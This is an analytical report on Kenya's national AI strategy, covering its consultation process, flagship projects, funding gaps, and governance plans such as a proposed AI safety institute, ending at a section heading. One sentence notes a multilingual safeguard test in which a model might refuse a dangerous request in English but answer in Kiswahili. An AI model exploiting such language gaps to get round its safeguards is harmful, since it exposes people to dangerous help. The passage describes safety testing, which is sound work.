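# Kenya's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030: how it was drafted, what it says and how it was received

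## How the strategy was drafted and what the consultation found

The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is the Kenyan government's first national plan for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy is responsible for it and launched it in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. As a policy document, it sets goals for the government but creates no legal duties for companies. It has three main areas, called pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation), and four supporting areas, called enablers (governance, talent, investment, and ethics, equity and inclusion). Each pillar and enabler has numbered actions called flagship projects.

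Kenyan officials had been working towards such a plan for some years. A government taskforce on blockchain and AI reported in 2019 that the hard part of regulating AI was protecting consumers, financial stability and human life while supporting innovation. The National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032 then called for an AI strategy. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya drafted a bill to regulate AI, but according to the Ministry, it lacked meaningful support from government, regulators, civil society or business. On 8 April 2024 the Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

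Kenya still had no AI law when the strategy was launched. The Data Protection Act of 2019 regulates automated decision-making, and laws on cybercrime and consumer protection cover some other issues. The Ministry judged these laws "insufficient to address the complexities of AI".

### Who ran the drafting and who paid for it

The final strategy doesn't date the stages of its drafting, so the dates here come from other records. The project began publicly on 8 April 2024, the same day the Bureau released its code. About 70 people from industry, academia, government and civil society met in Nairobi, according to Digital Watch's *Kenya launches project to develop National AI Strategy*. They discussed gaps in Kenya's AI sector and priorities for the strategy, and gave feedback on how the drafting should proceed, as Innovation Village reported. Consultation was still under way on 16 August, when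 the ICT board of the Kenya Private Sector Alliance (KEPSA) gathered comments from companies at a meeting linked to the Ministry's programme.

The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network that works on data for development, ran the project for the Ministry and led the interviews, focus groups and town halls. Funding came from the European Union and from Germany's development ministry, through GIZ, the German development agency. The Ministry also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for their support, without specifying what they gave. GIZ's FAIR Forward programme also gave technical advice throughout the process, according to BMZ Digital's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, the German development ministry's account of the launch.

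The drafters started with three in-person workshops for a large group of people working in or around AI. These produced a first version of the vision, guiding principles and list of topics. Participants then elected a smaller working group from among their peers. It met four times in person and twice online to check findings, choose priorities and comment on the text.

The working group had 24 members. Four came from GIZ, three from the Ministry and two from Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator. Microsoft, the Ministry of Defence, the Kenya Bureau of Standards, the Kenya Bankers Association and the Tony Blair Institute each had one. Most of the rest came from law firms, research organisations and small Kenyan technology companies. One of the lawyers, Richard Odongo of Bowmans, later told Bizcommunity that the aim was to address gaps in regulation, investment and skills (*Kenya launches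 national strategy for responsible AI development*). The list includes no trade union and nobody from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, the regulator with the most direct legal power over AI systems that use personal data.

A vote among peers gave GIZ, the funder's agency, more seats than anyone else, which is a little odd. Some members may have sat by virtue of their office, though the Ministry does not mention this. GIZ also held the only outside seat on the eight-person steering committee, alongside seven Ministry staff. This doesn't show that GIZ dictated any of the content, and the back page lists the Ministry as solely responsible for the text. But GIZ was represented at every level of the process, and no Kenyan organisation outside government was.

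### What people told the drafters

The Ministry collected views mainly through interviews, focus groups, town halls and an online survey. It doesn't report how many people took part in any of them or how many interviews and town halls it held, and it doesn't provide the survey questions. The findings are therefore best read as a list of concerns people raised. They can't show how common each concern was, even where the Ministry writes of a "majority".

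The drafters interviewed government representatives and what the Ministry calls "implementation and development partners", which presumably means donors and the organisations that carry out their projects. They were optimistic about Kenya's start-ups and its geothermal power, which could run data centres with low carbon emissions. They also complained that donors coordinate poorly, a criticism that carries some weight because some of them were probably donors themselves. They said that big technology companies crowd out smaller Kenyan firms, and that many Kenyans who work in AI stay stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation (labelling examples from which AI systems learn). Another problem was that many government records are still on paper, so nobody can use them to train models suited to Kenya.

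Several interviewees wanted places to test AI systems before release, including regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out products under supervision and with relaxed or provisional rules. They also wanted Kenya to define AI safety "in the context of the Global South". The Ministry does not record what that definition would contain, but the interviewees' other worries (privacy, misinformation, bias and the power of foreign companies) give some idea of what they had in mind.

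Focus group participants from industry, academia and civil society pressed for AI systems that use local languages and indigenous knowledge. They repeatedly raised data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data produced in it or about its people, because Kenya relies heavily on data centres abroad. The academics worried about funding and out-of-date curricula in public universities. Participants also warned that overregulation would hurt small and medium-sized firms most.

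Nine organisations held town halls, including technology hubs, a university and United Disabled Persons of Kenya. The Ministry describes the audience in one place as "citizens and technology practitioners" and in another as technology and innovation communities in county hubs. If the second description is more accurate, the town halls reached people outside Nairobi but not a cross-section of the public. Attendees feared job losses, a wider digital divide, misinformation and damage to critical thinking. They asked for cheaper access, such as through more smartphones, and for the government to consider a welfare system for workers who lose their jobs to automation.

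That last request is a useful test of how far the consultation shaped the plan because it is specific and would cost money. No flagship project includes it. The plan comes closest with a review of employment law and a general promise that the government will deal with displacement "proactively".

The online survey drew replies from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, mostly from people in academia, civil society and business. It was bound to miss most Kenyans, since the Ministry put internet use at 40.8% of the population in early 2024. Respondents ranked research and development as the top priority, followed by education and training, then ethical guidelines and regulation. This ranking is roughly what one would expect from a sample with many academics.

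Respondents were split between letting AI develop before imposing rules and setting clear laws and policies from the outset. The Ministry chose an approach closer to the first, with voluntary measures now and an Act later. Respondents agreed more on openness, and most wanted transparency in how AI systems reach decisions. There was also strong demand for independent bodies to oversee AI projects and assess their effects.

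Before the interviews, the drafters also drew up a stakeholder map, a standard planning tool that scores each group as high or low on its interest in the strategy and its influence over it. Planners use the scores to decide how closely to involve each group.

| Group | Examples | Interest | Influence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Start-up and telecoms associations, consultancies | High | High | Must be involved |
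| Researchers | Universities, Microsoft's Africa research institute | High | High | Must be involved |
| Investors and donors | GIZ, the EU, venture capital firms | High | High | Must be involved |
| Customers | Citizens, business associations, government departments | High | Low | Involved periodically |
| Infrastructure providers | Google, Nvidia, the Ministry itself | High | Low | Involved periodically |
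| Regulators | Data Protection Commissioner, Central Bank | Low | High | Keep informed |
| Communities | National Assembly, Law Society, African Union | Low | High | Keep informed |
| Media and advertising | Media Council, Editors Guild | Low | Low | Inform periodically |

Citizens appear on the map as a kind of customer, in the same box as the bankers' association and ranked below donors. Parliament and the regulators, who would have to pass and enforce any AI law, are listed as parties to keep informed. The drafters did not follow the map strictly, since the Kenya Bureau of Standards had a seat on the working group even though it is listed as a regulator. Some of the scoring is also hard to take seriously, because the Ministry, which owns the strategy, is rated as having low influence over it.

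### From 593 options to a list of projects

The *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (the January draft), which the Ministry released for public comment, shows most clearly how these findings connect to the final list of projects. The drafters first sorted the findings into strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges. For example, they counted a young workforce with digital skills as a strength and reliance on foreign data centres as a challenge. They then paired each of the first two categories with each of the last two, which gave four questions, and listed possible actions in answer to each.

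| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| How can Kenya use its strengths to take advantage of opportunities? | 202 |
| How can it use its strengths to reduce the challenges? | 156 |
| How can it tackle its limitations so as not to miss opportunities? | 98 |
| How can it act on its limitations to mitigate the challenges? | 137 |
| Total | 593 |

The options were then graded from A to D. An A meant an option was "vital to survival as Kenya", a B that it was important for success but not critical to survival, a C that it had some importance, and a D that its importance was unknown or nil. The drafters kept only the A options, grouped them into the seven pillars and enablers, and turned them into objectives and flagship projects. The January draft contains 86 flagship projects.

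This is a reasonable way to turn interview notes into a plan, but most of the judgement lies in the grading, which the January draft barely describes. It doesn't record who graded the options, how many received an A, or what happened when graders disagreed. The survival test doesn't seem to have been strict either. A campaign to publicise at least 50 successful start-ups made the list, and it is hard to see how Kenya's survival depends on that. It is impossible to tell whether the welfare system for displaced workers received a B or a C, or never became an option at all.

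The Ministry cut the four questions, the count of 593 and the grading scale from the final strategy. The final version still refers to "selected high priority options", but does not explain what the options were or how they were selected.

### The comment period and what changed

The drafters presented their work at two validation workshops, first to public-sector bodies and then to the wider AI community. The Ministry reports that participants were "largely in agreement with the strategy as presented". The January draft already contains this sentence, so both workshops must have taken place before the public saw the text.

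The public then had less than a week to comment. Digital Policy Alert, in *Ministry of Information, Communications, and Technology opened consultation*, dates the comment period from 14 to 19 January 2025. The Ministry's listing of the call (2025) was posted on a government website on 15 January with the same closing date, a Sunday. The Ministry cited the constitutional requirement for public participation in policy making in its notice, *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2025), and asked for written submissions on a template. KICTANet forwarded the call to its mailing list in *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025*, with a link to the Ministry's copy of the draft, which was dated 14 January and labelled "for Public Validation".

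Five or six days is very little time to comment on a 70-page document, especially after nine months of consultation with mostly invited participants. News coverage may also have given people the wrong idea of the draft. Business Daily's *Kenya moves to regulate artificial intelligence amid rising use* presented it as the start of AI regulation, but most of the draft's projects concern infrastructure, data, research and skills.

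The Ministry launched the final strategy less than ten weeks after comments closed. The two versions share most of their text, and these are the main differences of substance:

| Subject | January draft | Final strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | "An African leader" in AI research, innovation and commercialisation | "A regional leader" in the same fields |
| Misuse of AI | No separate passage in the introduction | A warning about automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance |
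| Enforcing safety standards | Conformity assessment (formal checks against a standard) and technical rules | The same, with "safety audits" added |
| Rights | A public awareness campaign on "AI rights" | The campaign, plus a project to "define AI rights" |
| Inclusion | No dedicated framework | A framework covering gender, disability and other under-represented groups |
| Priority sectors | Seven | Eight, with sustainability added |
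| Start-up funding | A target measure: AI start-ups that raise at least $10 million within five years | No such measure |

The change in the vision looks fairly minor. In the introduction to the final strategy, the Ministry still wants Kenya to be "an African leader in AI", and in the executive summary it wants the country to be Africa's leading hub for AI models. Someone probably edited the vision without updating these passages.

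The additions on misuse, audits and inclusion are more substantial. The executive summary also gained a sentence on data sovereignty, cybersecurity and ethical oversight, so the revisions as a whole lean towards security and protection. The new project on "AI rights" fills a gap, because the January draft promised to educate the public about rights that nobody had defined. From the context, these seem to be the rights of people on whom AI is used, not rights for AI systems. However, the final strategy omits the January draft's passage on strengthening existing policy and regulation, in which the drafters argued that Kenya could set an example to its neighbours on ethical AI.

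It is unclear whether public comments led to any of these changes. The final strategy's account of its method ends with the validation workshops and omits the January comment period. It does not list the submissions or explain which edits were made in response to them.

The final version also shows signs of haste. Each of its five chapters opens with a line of placeholder Latin that would normally be replaced with a heading. The section on skills shortages still contains an editor's instruction from the January draft to "expand this definition", which nobody carried out. The January draft lists "COP AI" among the stakeholders, and the final strategy expands this to "Conference of the Parties on AI", which sounds like a treaty body. The drafters most likely meant a community of practice, the Ministry's term elsewhere for a group of Kenyan AI practitioners. These errors do not affect the policy,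 but they suggest that nobody read the whole text closely between January and March.

More than 500 people attended the launch on 27 March at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre. William Kabogo, the minister in charge, said that Kenya "will not be a spectator", according to the Ministry's account, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*. John Tanui, the senior civil servant for ICT, spoke about carrying out the plan and pointed to innovation hubs and to a centre for digital and AI skills that the government had recently opened with the United Nations Development Programme. Much of the praise for the consultation came from people with a stake in it. Melissa Omino, the drafting team's legal expert, told BMZ Digital that the process had grounded the strategy in "a holistic Kenyan perspective". The deputy ambassador of Germany, which was a funder, called the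 process a global example.

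## What the strategy commits to on infrastructure, data, research, talent and money

Each of the seven pillars and enablers has one goal, several objectives, and flagship projects under each objective. The Ministry also lists the outcomes it hopes for and the performance indicators it will use to judge them. The data pillar's goal, for instance, is a "robust and sustainable data ecosystem". One of its objectives is to encourage open, high-quality datasets for training AI. A project under that objective is to create local data labs, and the indicator is the number of labs.

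By a count of the tables in the final strategy, this adds up to 27 objectives, 87 flagship projects and 47 indicators.

| Area | Type | Objectives | Flagship projects | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Pillar | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Data | Pillar | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Research and innovation | Pillar | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Talent | Enabler | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Governance | Enabler | 4 | 13 | 5 |
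| Investment | Enabler | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Ethics, equity and inclusion | Enabler | 3 | 11 | 6 |

The strategy classes infrastructure as a pillar and talent as an enabler, but talent has more projects, so the distinction matters less than the names suggest. The governance and ethics sections cover plans for laws, standards and safety. The other five areas cover what Kenya intends to build, teach and pay for.

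### Where Kenya started

The Ministry's baseline figures date from 2023 and early 2024. The *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026), a follow-up plan developed under the Ministry, includes some newer figures. The government released the roadmap on 31 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap*.

| Measure | Figure | Where reported |
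|---|---|---|
| Internet penetration, March 2024 | 40.8% (22.71 million users) | Final strategy |
| Access to 5G, early 2024 | 0.6% | Final strategy |
| Infrastructure rank, 2023 AI readiness index | 101st | Final strategy |
| Overall rank, 2024 AI readiness index | 93rd | Roadmap |
| Households with fixed broadband | 12% | Roadmap |
| Average home broadband speed | 15.4 Mbps (world average 102.48) | Roadmap |

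The Ministry doesn't explain whether the 0.6% refers to people within range of a 5G signal or to people who use one. The rank of 101st comes from an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, and the Ministry pairs it with an infrastructure score of 40.19%. It gives the same score for the government's readiness to use AI in public services, so at least one of the two is probably a copying error. Both may be Kenya's overall result for 2023, entered in the wrong rows. That would be consistent with the roadmap's overall score of 44 for 2024, and would mean Kenya rose eight places in a year, from 101st to 93rd. If 101st is a rank for infrastructure alone, the two ranks aren't comparable.

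Kenya did better on innovation capacity in the 2023 index, scoring 48.8% against a sub-Saharan African average of 32.93%. This fits the final strategy's general picture of a country with capable people and start-ups but too little computing power, data and money.

### Infrastructure

The infrastructure commitments are probably the most expensive in the strategy. The Ministry plans a national broadband programme, more edge computing (processing data close to where people use it) and three AI-capable data centres within five years. The data centres are to meet TIA-942, an American standard for features of the building such as power, cooling and cabling. The requirement is sensible, but a data centre could meet it without any graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The indicator for the data centres has "GPUs" in brackets after the name of the standard but gives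 no number, so it is unclear how much computing power the three should provide between them.

The roadmap gives more detail on the same three data centres, which are to be cooled mainly by liquid and powered by geothermal energy from the Rift Valley. They should use less than 1.3 units of electricity in total for every unit that reaches the computers, and meet a reliability grade that lets staff service equipment without shutting the site down. But the Ministry concedes in the roadmap that irregular supply and high electricity prices are "major barriers" to AI data centres in Kenya. Nation's *Real test lies ahead for Kenya’s new AI roadmap* puts power generation first among the conditions for success that the government identified.

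The final strategy's only project on electricity is a review of the power supply to digital infrastructure, which aims to raise the share of green energy. Its indicator is the percentage of green energy in data centres' supply, which does not measure whether power cuts continue.

The final strategy mentions a plan to lay more than 100,000 km of fibre by 2027 with private partners. The roadmap puts the existing network at 13,590 km and the government's share of the target at 52,000 km. The 13,590 km seems to refer to the government's backbone, so the state had built about a quarter of its share two years before the deadline.

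On cybersecurity, the Ministry wants detection systems across critical sectors and a task force to respond to threats that involve AI. The task force would sit inside a national cybersecurity operations centre that was still a proposal. The indicator, a 100% pass rate on security audits, is one of the plan's few numerical targets, but not a very good one, because the easiest way to meet it is to make the audits less demanding.

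### Data

The main data project is a national data policy and strategy. The Ministry also plans a legal framework for sharing data, common standards across government, and a task force with members from the counties, business and civil society. It wants to classify and regulate access to data "collected within Kenya and from Kenyans", and to strengthen data residency rules, which require organisations to keep certain data inside the country. Data could still cross borders under controls. Local data labs would supply researchers and developers with clean, checked datasets.

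These projects respond to the worry about data sovereignty that ran through the consultation. Stricter residency rules would oblige companies to store more data in Kenya, which doesn't yet have the data centres for heavy AI work. If the rules take effect before those centres are built, Kenyan start-ups could end up with less computing power at a higher price. The Ministry doesn't discuss this risk or link the date of the rules to the completion of the data centres.

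The Ministry accepts that slow digitisation of government records "will delay the adoption of AI technologies", yet none of the 11 data projects is to digitise records. Data labs can't clean datasets that exist only on paper, though other government programmes may cover digitisation.

The indicators for this pillar are some of the hardest to use. One is the percentage of Kenyan data that meets "the standards of sovereignty", which the Ministry doesn't define. Another is the percentage reduction in data silos (collections that one office holds and others can't use), but there is no starting count to measure a reduction against.

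### Research and innovation

The research pillar fits Kenya's circumstances best. The Ministry wants centres of excellence in different regions, better science parks and technology hubs, and closer ties between universities and companies. It prioritises AI models that address social problems, especially small ones and those that run on local devices such as phones. These need far less computing power and can work with a poor internet connection. Kenya has slow broadband, few GPUs and many languages that large foreign models handle badly, so this aim is much more realistic than competing with the leading AI companies.

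The indicator doesn't match the project. The January draft used the percentage of AI models that address local challenges, but the final strategy uses the number of "locally developed foundational AI models". That term usually describes large, general-purpose models, which are close to the opposite of what the project is for. The Ministry may just mean basic models that others can build on, but it doesn't define the term.

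The pillar also includes a toolkit that would give 500 AI start-ups access to data centres, public data, development tools and free cloud credits. A review of procurement regulations would ensure that the government favours AI products developed in Kenya. Interviewees had described the government as an "anchor of demand" for AI, and such a preference would cost much less than a data centre. It would need a definition of "locally developed", however, because many start-ups build their products on a foreign company's model and the Ministry doesn't say whether those would qualify.

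### Talent

Under the talent enabler, schools at all levels would teach AI and data science as part of the curriculum, and universities and technical colleges would teach common courses on AI. The Ministry also plans to train people to teach the subject. Existing government schemes for digital trainees and interns would add specialisms in AI and data analysis. For skills gaps that Kenyans can't yet fill, the strategy includes a national programme to recruit foreign specialists and a review of work visas.

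According to the Ministry, only 25% of university graduates complete a course in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Interviewees said more than 40,000 people had received AI training, but the shortage is in advanced skills, such as designing and training models.

The list could have been better edited. Training for trainers appears as two separate projects, and partnerships for training and job placement appear both as an objective and as a project under a different objective. The Ministry repeatedly warns that skilled Kenyans may leave for better pay abroad, so it is odd that two projects aim to attract foreign specialists and none is designed specifically to retain Kenyan ones. The only project that might help to keep them is a general one for mentoring and career development.

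The final strategy's talent indicators are vaguer than those in the January draft. The draft would have tracked the share of the workforce with advanced AI and data certificates, and the number of universities and technical colleges with common AI courses. The final strategy replaces both with the number of people with "Deep AI skills", a term it does not define.

### Investment

To attract private money, the Ministry plans special economic zones for AI (areas where companies get tax and customs advantages), partnerships with venture capital firms, and training for at least 1,000 potential investors. It would also encourage pension funds to invest in Kenyan AI research and companies. It doesn't specify the incentives, or how it would protect pensioners if the companies failed, as many start-ups do.

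The main public commitment is an innovation fund that would give grants for AI development. The money would come from "the R&D 2% of GDP" in the National Research Fund, the state body that pays for research. The National Treasury's *Budget Highlights* (2025) lists total spending for 2025/26 as Sh4,291.9 billion, or 22.3% of GDP, which implies that 2% of GDP would be around Sh385 billion a year. For comparison, the Treasury set aside Sh405.1 billion as the equitable share for county governments.

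It is very doubtful that the National Research Fund receives anything like this. The Ministry itself complains of a lack of government-funded AI research. *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) found that most of the money for AI research in Kenya still comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. The Fund did call for proposals on uses of AI in cultural heritage in 2025. The indicator for the innovation fund is the percentage of the National Research Fund that goes to AI, which could be high even if the amount is small.

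### Following one project through: the chip plant

A national semiconductor plant that will produce "AI-specific chips domestically within five years" is the strategy's boldest promise. It rests on the reasonable finding that a few suppliers in rich countries dominate the market for GPUs and other AI chips, and that export controls, high prices or shortages could cut Kenya off. The Ministry therefore set an objective to make AI hardware in Kenya and "reduce reliance on foreign technology providers". The strategy expects the plant to provide more chips for local use and exports to the rest of Africa. The indicators are the "number of semiconductors manufactured", the number exported and the number of new jobs.

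The number of semiconductors manufactured can't show whether the original problem has gone away. A simple sensor chip counts the same as an AI processor, so a plant that made a million cheap components and no AI chips would score very well. The figure also doesn't measure reliance on imports. A Kenyan plant would have to buy most of its machines, chemicals and design software abroad, and the countries that restrict chip exports also restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

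The Ministry lists "inconsistent electricity and water supply" among Kenya's limitations and calls it a significant barrier to AI. Chip plants are unusually sensitive to interruptions in either because they run day and night, a brief dip in voltage can ruin the chips in production, and they need large volumes of extremely pure water. No flagship project deals with water, and the one on electricity is about green energy in digital infrastructure, not reliable supply to factories. The talent projects don't mention chip engineering.

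The Ministry doesn't seem fully committed to the plant. Elsewhere in the final strategy, it writes only that Kenya "will explore the establishment" of factories for AI hardware. *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, from CIPIT, the Strathmore University law centre where the drafting team's legal expert works, introduces the factories with "looking further ahead", although the plant has the same five-year deadline as the data centres. The roadmap's table of contents has several chapters on data centres and networks but none on making chips. Kenya is very unlikely to produce AI chips by 2030. The device assembly centres under the same objective are more modest and more likely to succeed.

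### Indicators, dates and responsibilities

The chip plant is an extreme case, but the weakness in its indicators is common. Only two of the strategy's 47 indicators include a target number: a 100% pass rate on security audits, and two public-private partnership projects within five years. A third, the adoption of a national data policy, can at least be judged as met or not met. None of the indicators has a baseline. If Kenya has 300 AI start-ups in 2030, readers won't be able to judge from the final strategy whether that is a success, because it gives neither the number of start-ups in 2025 nor a target.

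Some of the projects have numerical targets, such as the three data centres and the 500 start-ups. These are easy to check, but they measure whether the government did what it planned rather than what difference this made.

Kenya's April 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI policies is more positive, with the Ministry describing "measurable KPIs" for every theme and a structured system for tracking progress. The Ministry adds that the strategy has not yet been evaluated, though an evaluation is planned. Most of the indicators are measurable in the sense that they refer to things someone could count. The Ministry could still collect baselines, but the longer it waits, the harder it will be to reconstruct the position in 2025. The final strategy lists a monitoring and evaluation framework among its future milestones.

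The final strategy has no yearly timetable either. The Ministry describes a "phased approach" that begins with policy, infrastructure and training and moves on to research hubs and pilot projects, but it does not date the phases. The roadmap gives some dates. The fibre network, for example, has phases for 2025–2027, 2027–2030 and 2030–2035, the last of which falls almost entirely after the strategy ends.

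The lack of named agencies may be the bigger problem. The Ministry needs other parts of government to rewrite the school curriculum, change visa rules, amend procurement regulations or offer tax breaks to pension funds, but the final strategy doesn't assign any of its projects to a lead agency. It only describes broad roles, with government providing guidance, companies innovating, universities doing research and civil society monitoring fairness. Thiga describes a planned oversight arrangement that includes an AI task force, but notes that its timeline is "still to be determined". In the final strategy, that task force is part of a proposed committee on data governance, which would give it little authority over schools or visas.

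### The Sh152 billion

In a report on the launch, *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, Kimani (2025) wrote that the government needed at least Sh152 billion by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure, and credited the figure to "the report". The state broadcaster KBC used the same sum in its headline, *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan*. The final strategy contains neither this figure nor a budget. Kimani may have meant another document from the launch, but the origin of the number is unclear, and readers cannot check what it includes without the calculation behind it.

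Spread over five years, Sh152 billion is about Sh30 billion a year, or 0.7% of the government's 2025/26 budget, which is large for a single policy but not impossible. If the National Research Fund actually received 2% of GDP, less than five months of its income would pay for the whole strategy.

The infrastructure half looks too small for what the Ministry wants to build. At the exchange rate implied by the press figures, it comes to about $590 million for the broadband programme, three data centres and the chip plant. A factory for advanced AI chips costs more than $10 billion. A plant for older, simpler chips would be much cheaper, but its products wouldn't replace the GPUs that Kenya imports.

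There is no evidence that the government funded the Sh152 billion. William Kabogo, the minister, told the launch audience that a future AI Bill would provide a framework for funding, which suggests that the money wasn't in place at the time. The first budget after the launch cut the allocation for the "digital superhighway", the government's main digital infrastructure programme, by 22%, from Sh16.3 billion to Sh12.7 billion, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Sh12.7bn allocated to digital superhighway as Treasury trims ICT budget in 2025/26*. Even if all of that had gone to the AI strategy, it would not have covered the roughly Sh15 billion a year that the infrastructure half requires.

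A year after the launch, *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* (Njaaga, 2026) still described the cost as a financing challenge the government had "yet to fully resolve". The roadmap's table of contents has no chapter on costs. The Sh152 billion was an estimate of what the strategy would need, so headlines that called it a budget were misleading.

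## Governance, ethics and the treatment of risk and safety

Most of the flagship projects under the strategy's governance enabler are plans to write rules later. These projects and the ethics, equity and inclusion enabler contain most of the government's response to the risks of AI, including a national safety institute, for which the Ministry gives only an eight-word description.

### Voluntary rules first, an Act later

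The Ministry plans a national policy on AI and emerging technologies, a national cybersecurity policy, and a review of the laws on employment, intellectual property and computer crime. In the meantime, it wants to "proactively implement a soft regulatory framework", meaning guidelines, codes and standards that carry no legal penalty. Regulatory sandboxes would run at the same time and supply evidence for later rules. An AI and Other Emerging Technologies Act would come last, "as AI matures in Kenya".

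There is a decent case for this order, since Kenya's AI companies are mostly small and a law written in 2025 could be out of date before anyone enforced it. But the Act has no set trigger, because the Ministry doesn't say whether AI will count as "mature" when enough companies sell it, when enough people use it or when it causes enough harm. The Ministry also warns that AI development "might outpace the ability to govern it effectively", which is a reason to start on the Act early.

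The Ministry's plan for the sandboxes also needs more thought, as it doesn't name a regulator to run them. Kenya has no AI-specific rules for the sandboxes to relax, so firms would need temporary relief from data protection, consumer or financial law, and the regulators in those fields would have to take part.

The strategy describes at length the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment. None of Kenya's flagship projects would sort AI systems by risk in this way. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030*, a commentary for companies, nevertheless treats risk classification as one of the areas where later Kenyan rules are likely.

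One project under the investment enabler, a review of AI policy and regulation to create "a favourable investment environment", could conflict with the safety work. Clear rules can attract investors, and the Ministry argues that legal uncertainty currently deters them. However, some safety rules will cost companies money, and the strategy gives no guidance on which aim should take priority.

The Ministry also complains that several bodies regulate AI separately. It measures progress on this by the number of policies that form a "harmonised framework", although one good policy would probably unify regulation better than several.

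### What the Data Protection Act already covers

Kenya's existing law on automated decisions is stronger than the strategy's brief mentions of it suggest. Section 35 of the 2019 *Data Protection Act*, as published by Kenya Law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or significantly affects them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has consented.

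If a lending app refuses a loan without human involvement, the lender can probably rely on the contract or consent exception, but it must still tell the customer in writing that software alone made the decision. The customer can then ask the lender to reconsider or to make a new decision that doesn't rely on software alone, and the lender must report the outcome within a reasonable period. If the lender relies on consent, Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* also require it to disclose any relevant automated decision-making when it asks for that consent.

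The word "solely" limits this protection. If a loan officer approves whatever the software recommends, the lender can argue that a human made the decision. The Act also protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, which leaves out many AI harms. For example, the fertiliser recommendation system planned in the strategy could give thousands of farmers bad advice without making a decision about any of them, and section 35 would not require anyone to test it first.

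The Ministry doesn't make this argument in any detail. It calls Kenya's legal frameworks "robust" in its table of strengths and insufficient in its table of limitations. The drafters seem to have meant that the laws are a good foundation with gaps. But they describe the gaps only in general terms, such as "ethical concerns" and "safe deployment", and never identify a harm that a particular law fails to cover. Anyone reviewing the legislation would first have to identify such harms.

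The complaint is about growth as well as protection. The Ministry argues that unclear rules slow the adoption of AI in government and regulated industries. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) similarly describes the lack of responsive regulation as limiting "optimal AI adoption".

### Safety standards, audits and the proposed institute

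Objective 5.2 is to develop "risk and safety frameworks", and it has three flagship projects.

The first is to write local ethical and safety standards. Some of this work was already done, because the Kenya Bureau of Standards had drafted its code of practice. The Ministry doesn't explain what would make a standard local, but language is one obvious possibility. Vij (2026) describes an exercise in which participants from several governments, including Kenya's, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in ten languages, one of them Kiswahili. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Kiswahili, and foreign developers have less reason than Kenyans to check for this.

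The Ministry would then apply the standards through "conformity assessment schemes/safety audits and technical specifications/regulations". Technical specifications are usually voluntary, whereas technical regulations are usually compulsory. A conformity assessment often happens before sale, while an audit can look more broadly at how an organisation runs a system already in use. The strategy doesn't specify which of these Kenya would use, which AI systems they would cover, who would do the checking or what would happen to a system that failed. Many Kenyan products also depend on models that foreign companies run on servers abroad, and the strategy doesn't explain how Kenyan auditors would get access to them.

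The third project reads, in full, "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute". The final strategy has no further description of it. These are the main things a reader would need to know:

| Question about the institute | Answer in the final strategy |
|---|---|
| Would it test models, write standards or advise ministers? | Not stated |
| Could it demand information or stop a system's release? | Not stated |
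| Would it be independent or part of the Ministry? | Not stated |
| How many staff would it have, and with what skills? | Not stated |
| What would it cost, and who would pay? | Not stated |
| When would it open? | Not stated |

The Ministry set a five-year deadline for the chip plant and a target of 500 companies for the start-up toolkit, but no comparable deadline or target for the institute. The indicator for the whole objective is the number of ethical and safety policies and regulations adopted, so the Ministry could score well on it without opening the institute.

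Independence is probably the most important of these omissions. Respondents to the online survey strongly favoured independent bodies to oversee AI, and the institute is the closest thing to one in the plan. If it were part of the Ministry, it would have to judge AI systems that the Ministry was promoting or buying.

### Kenya's place in the international network

In November 2024, before the Ministry published the strategy, Kenya became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the only African one, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, represented the country. Kenya News Agency quoted him as saying that the network would build shared technical expertise and make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations".

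The final strategy, published four months later, doesn't mention this membership. It refers to AI safety institutes only in a passage on Britain's 2023 summit. Two governance projects, one on AI diplomacy and one on aligning standards with other countries, could cover work with the network, but neither mentions the network or the proposed institute. The omission is strange, because membership is the best argument for having an institute. Membership would give Kenyan staff access to methods and colleagues that the country could not easily afford alone.

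The network has since changed its focus. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, still listed Kenya as a member in mid-2026. It credits named institutes in Singapore, Canada and France with new guidance, but doesn't name a Kenyan one.

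Some of this guidance would suit a small institute. The network's first best-practice document covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and find out what a model can really do. The French institute's contribution covers working with limited money and staff. According to AISI's summary, it advises identifying first the decision a test will inform, and running light tests before expensive ones. Kenya could use both for its planned safety audits, whether or not the institute opens.

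### Ethics rules for the public sector

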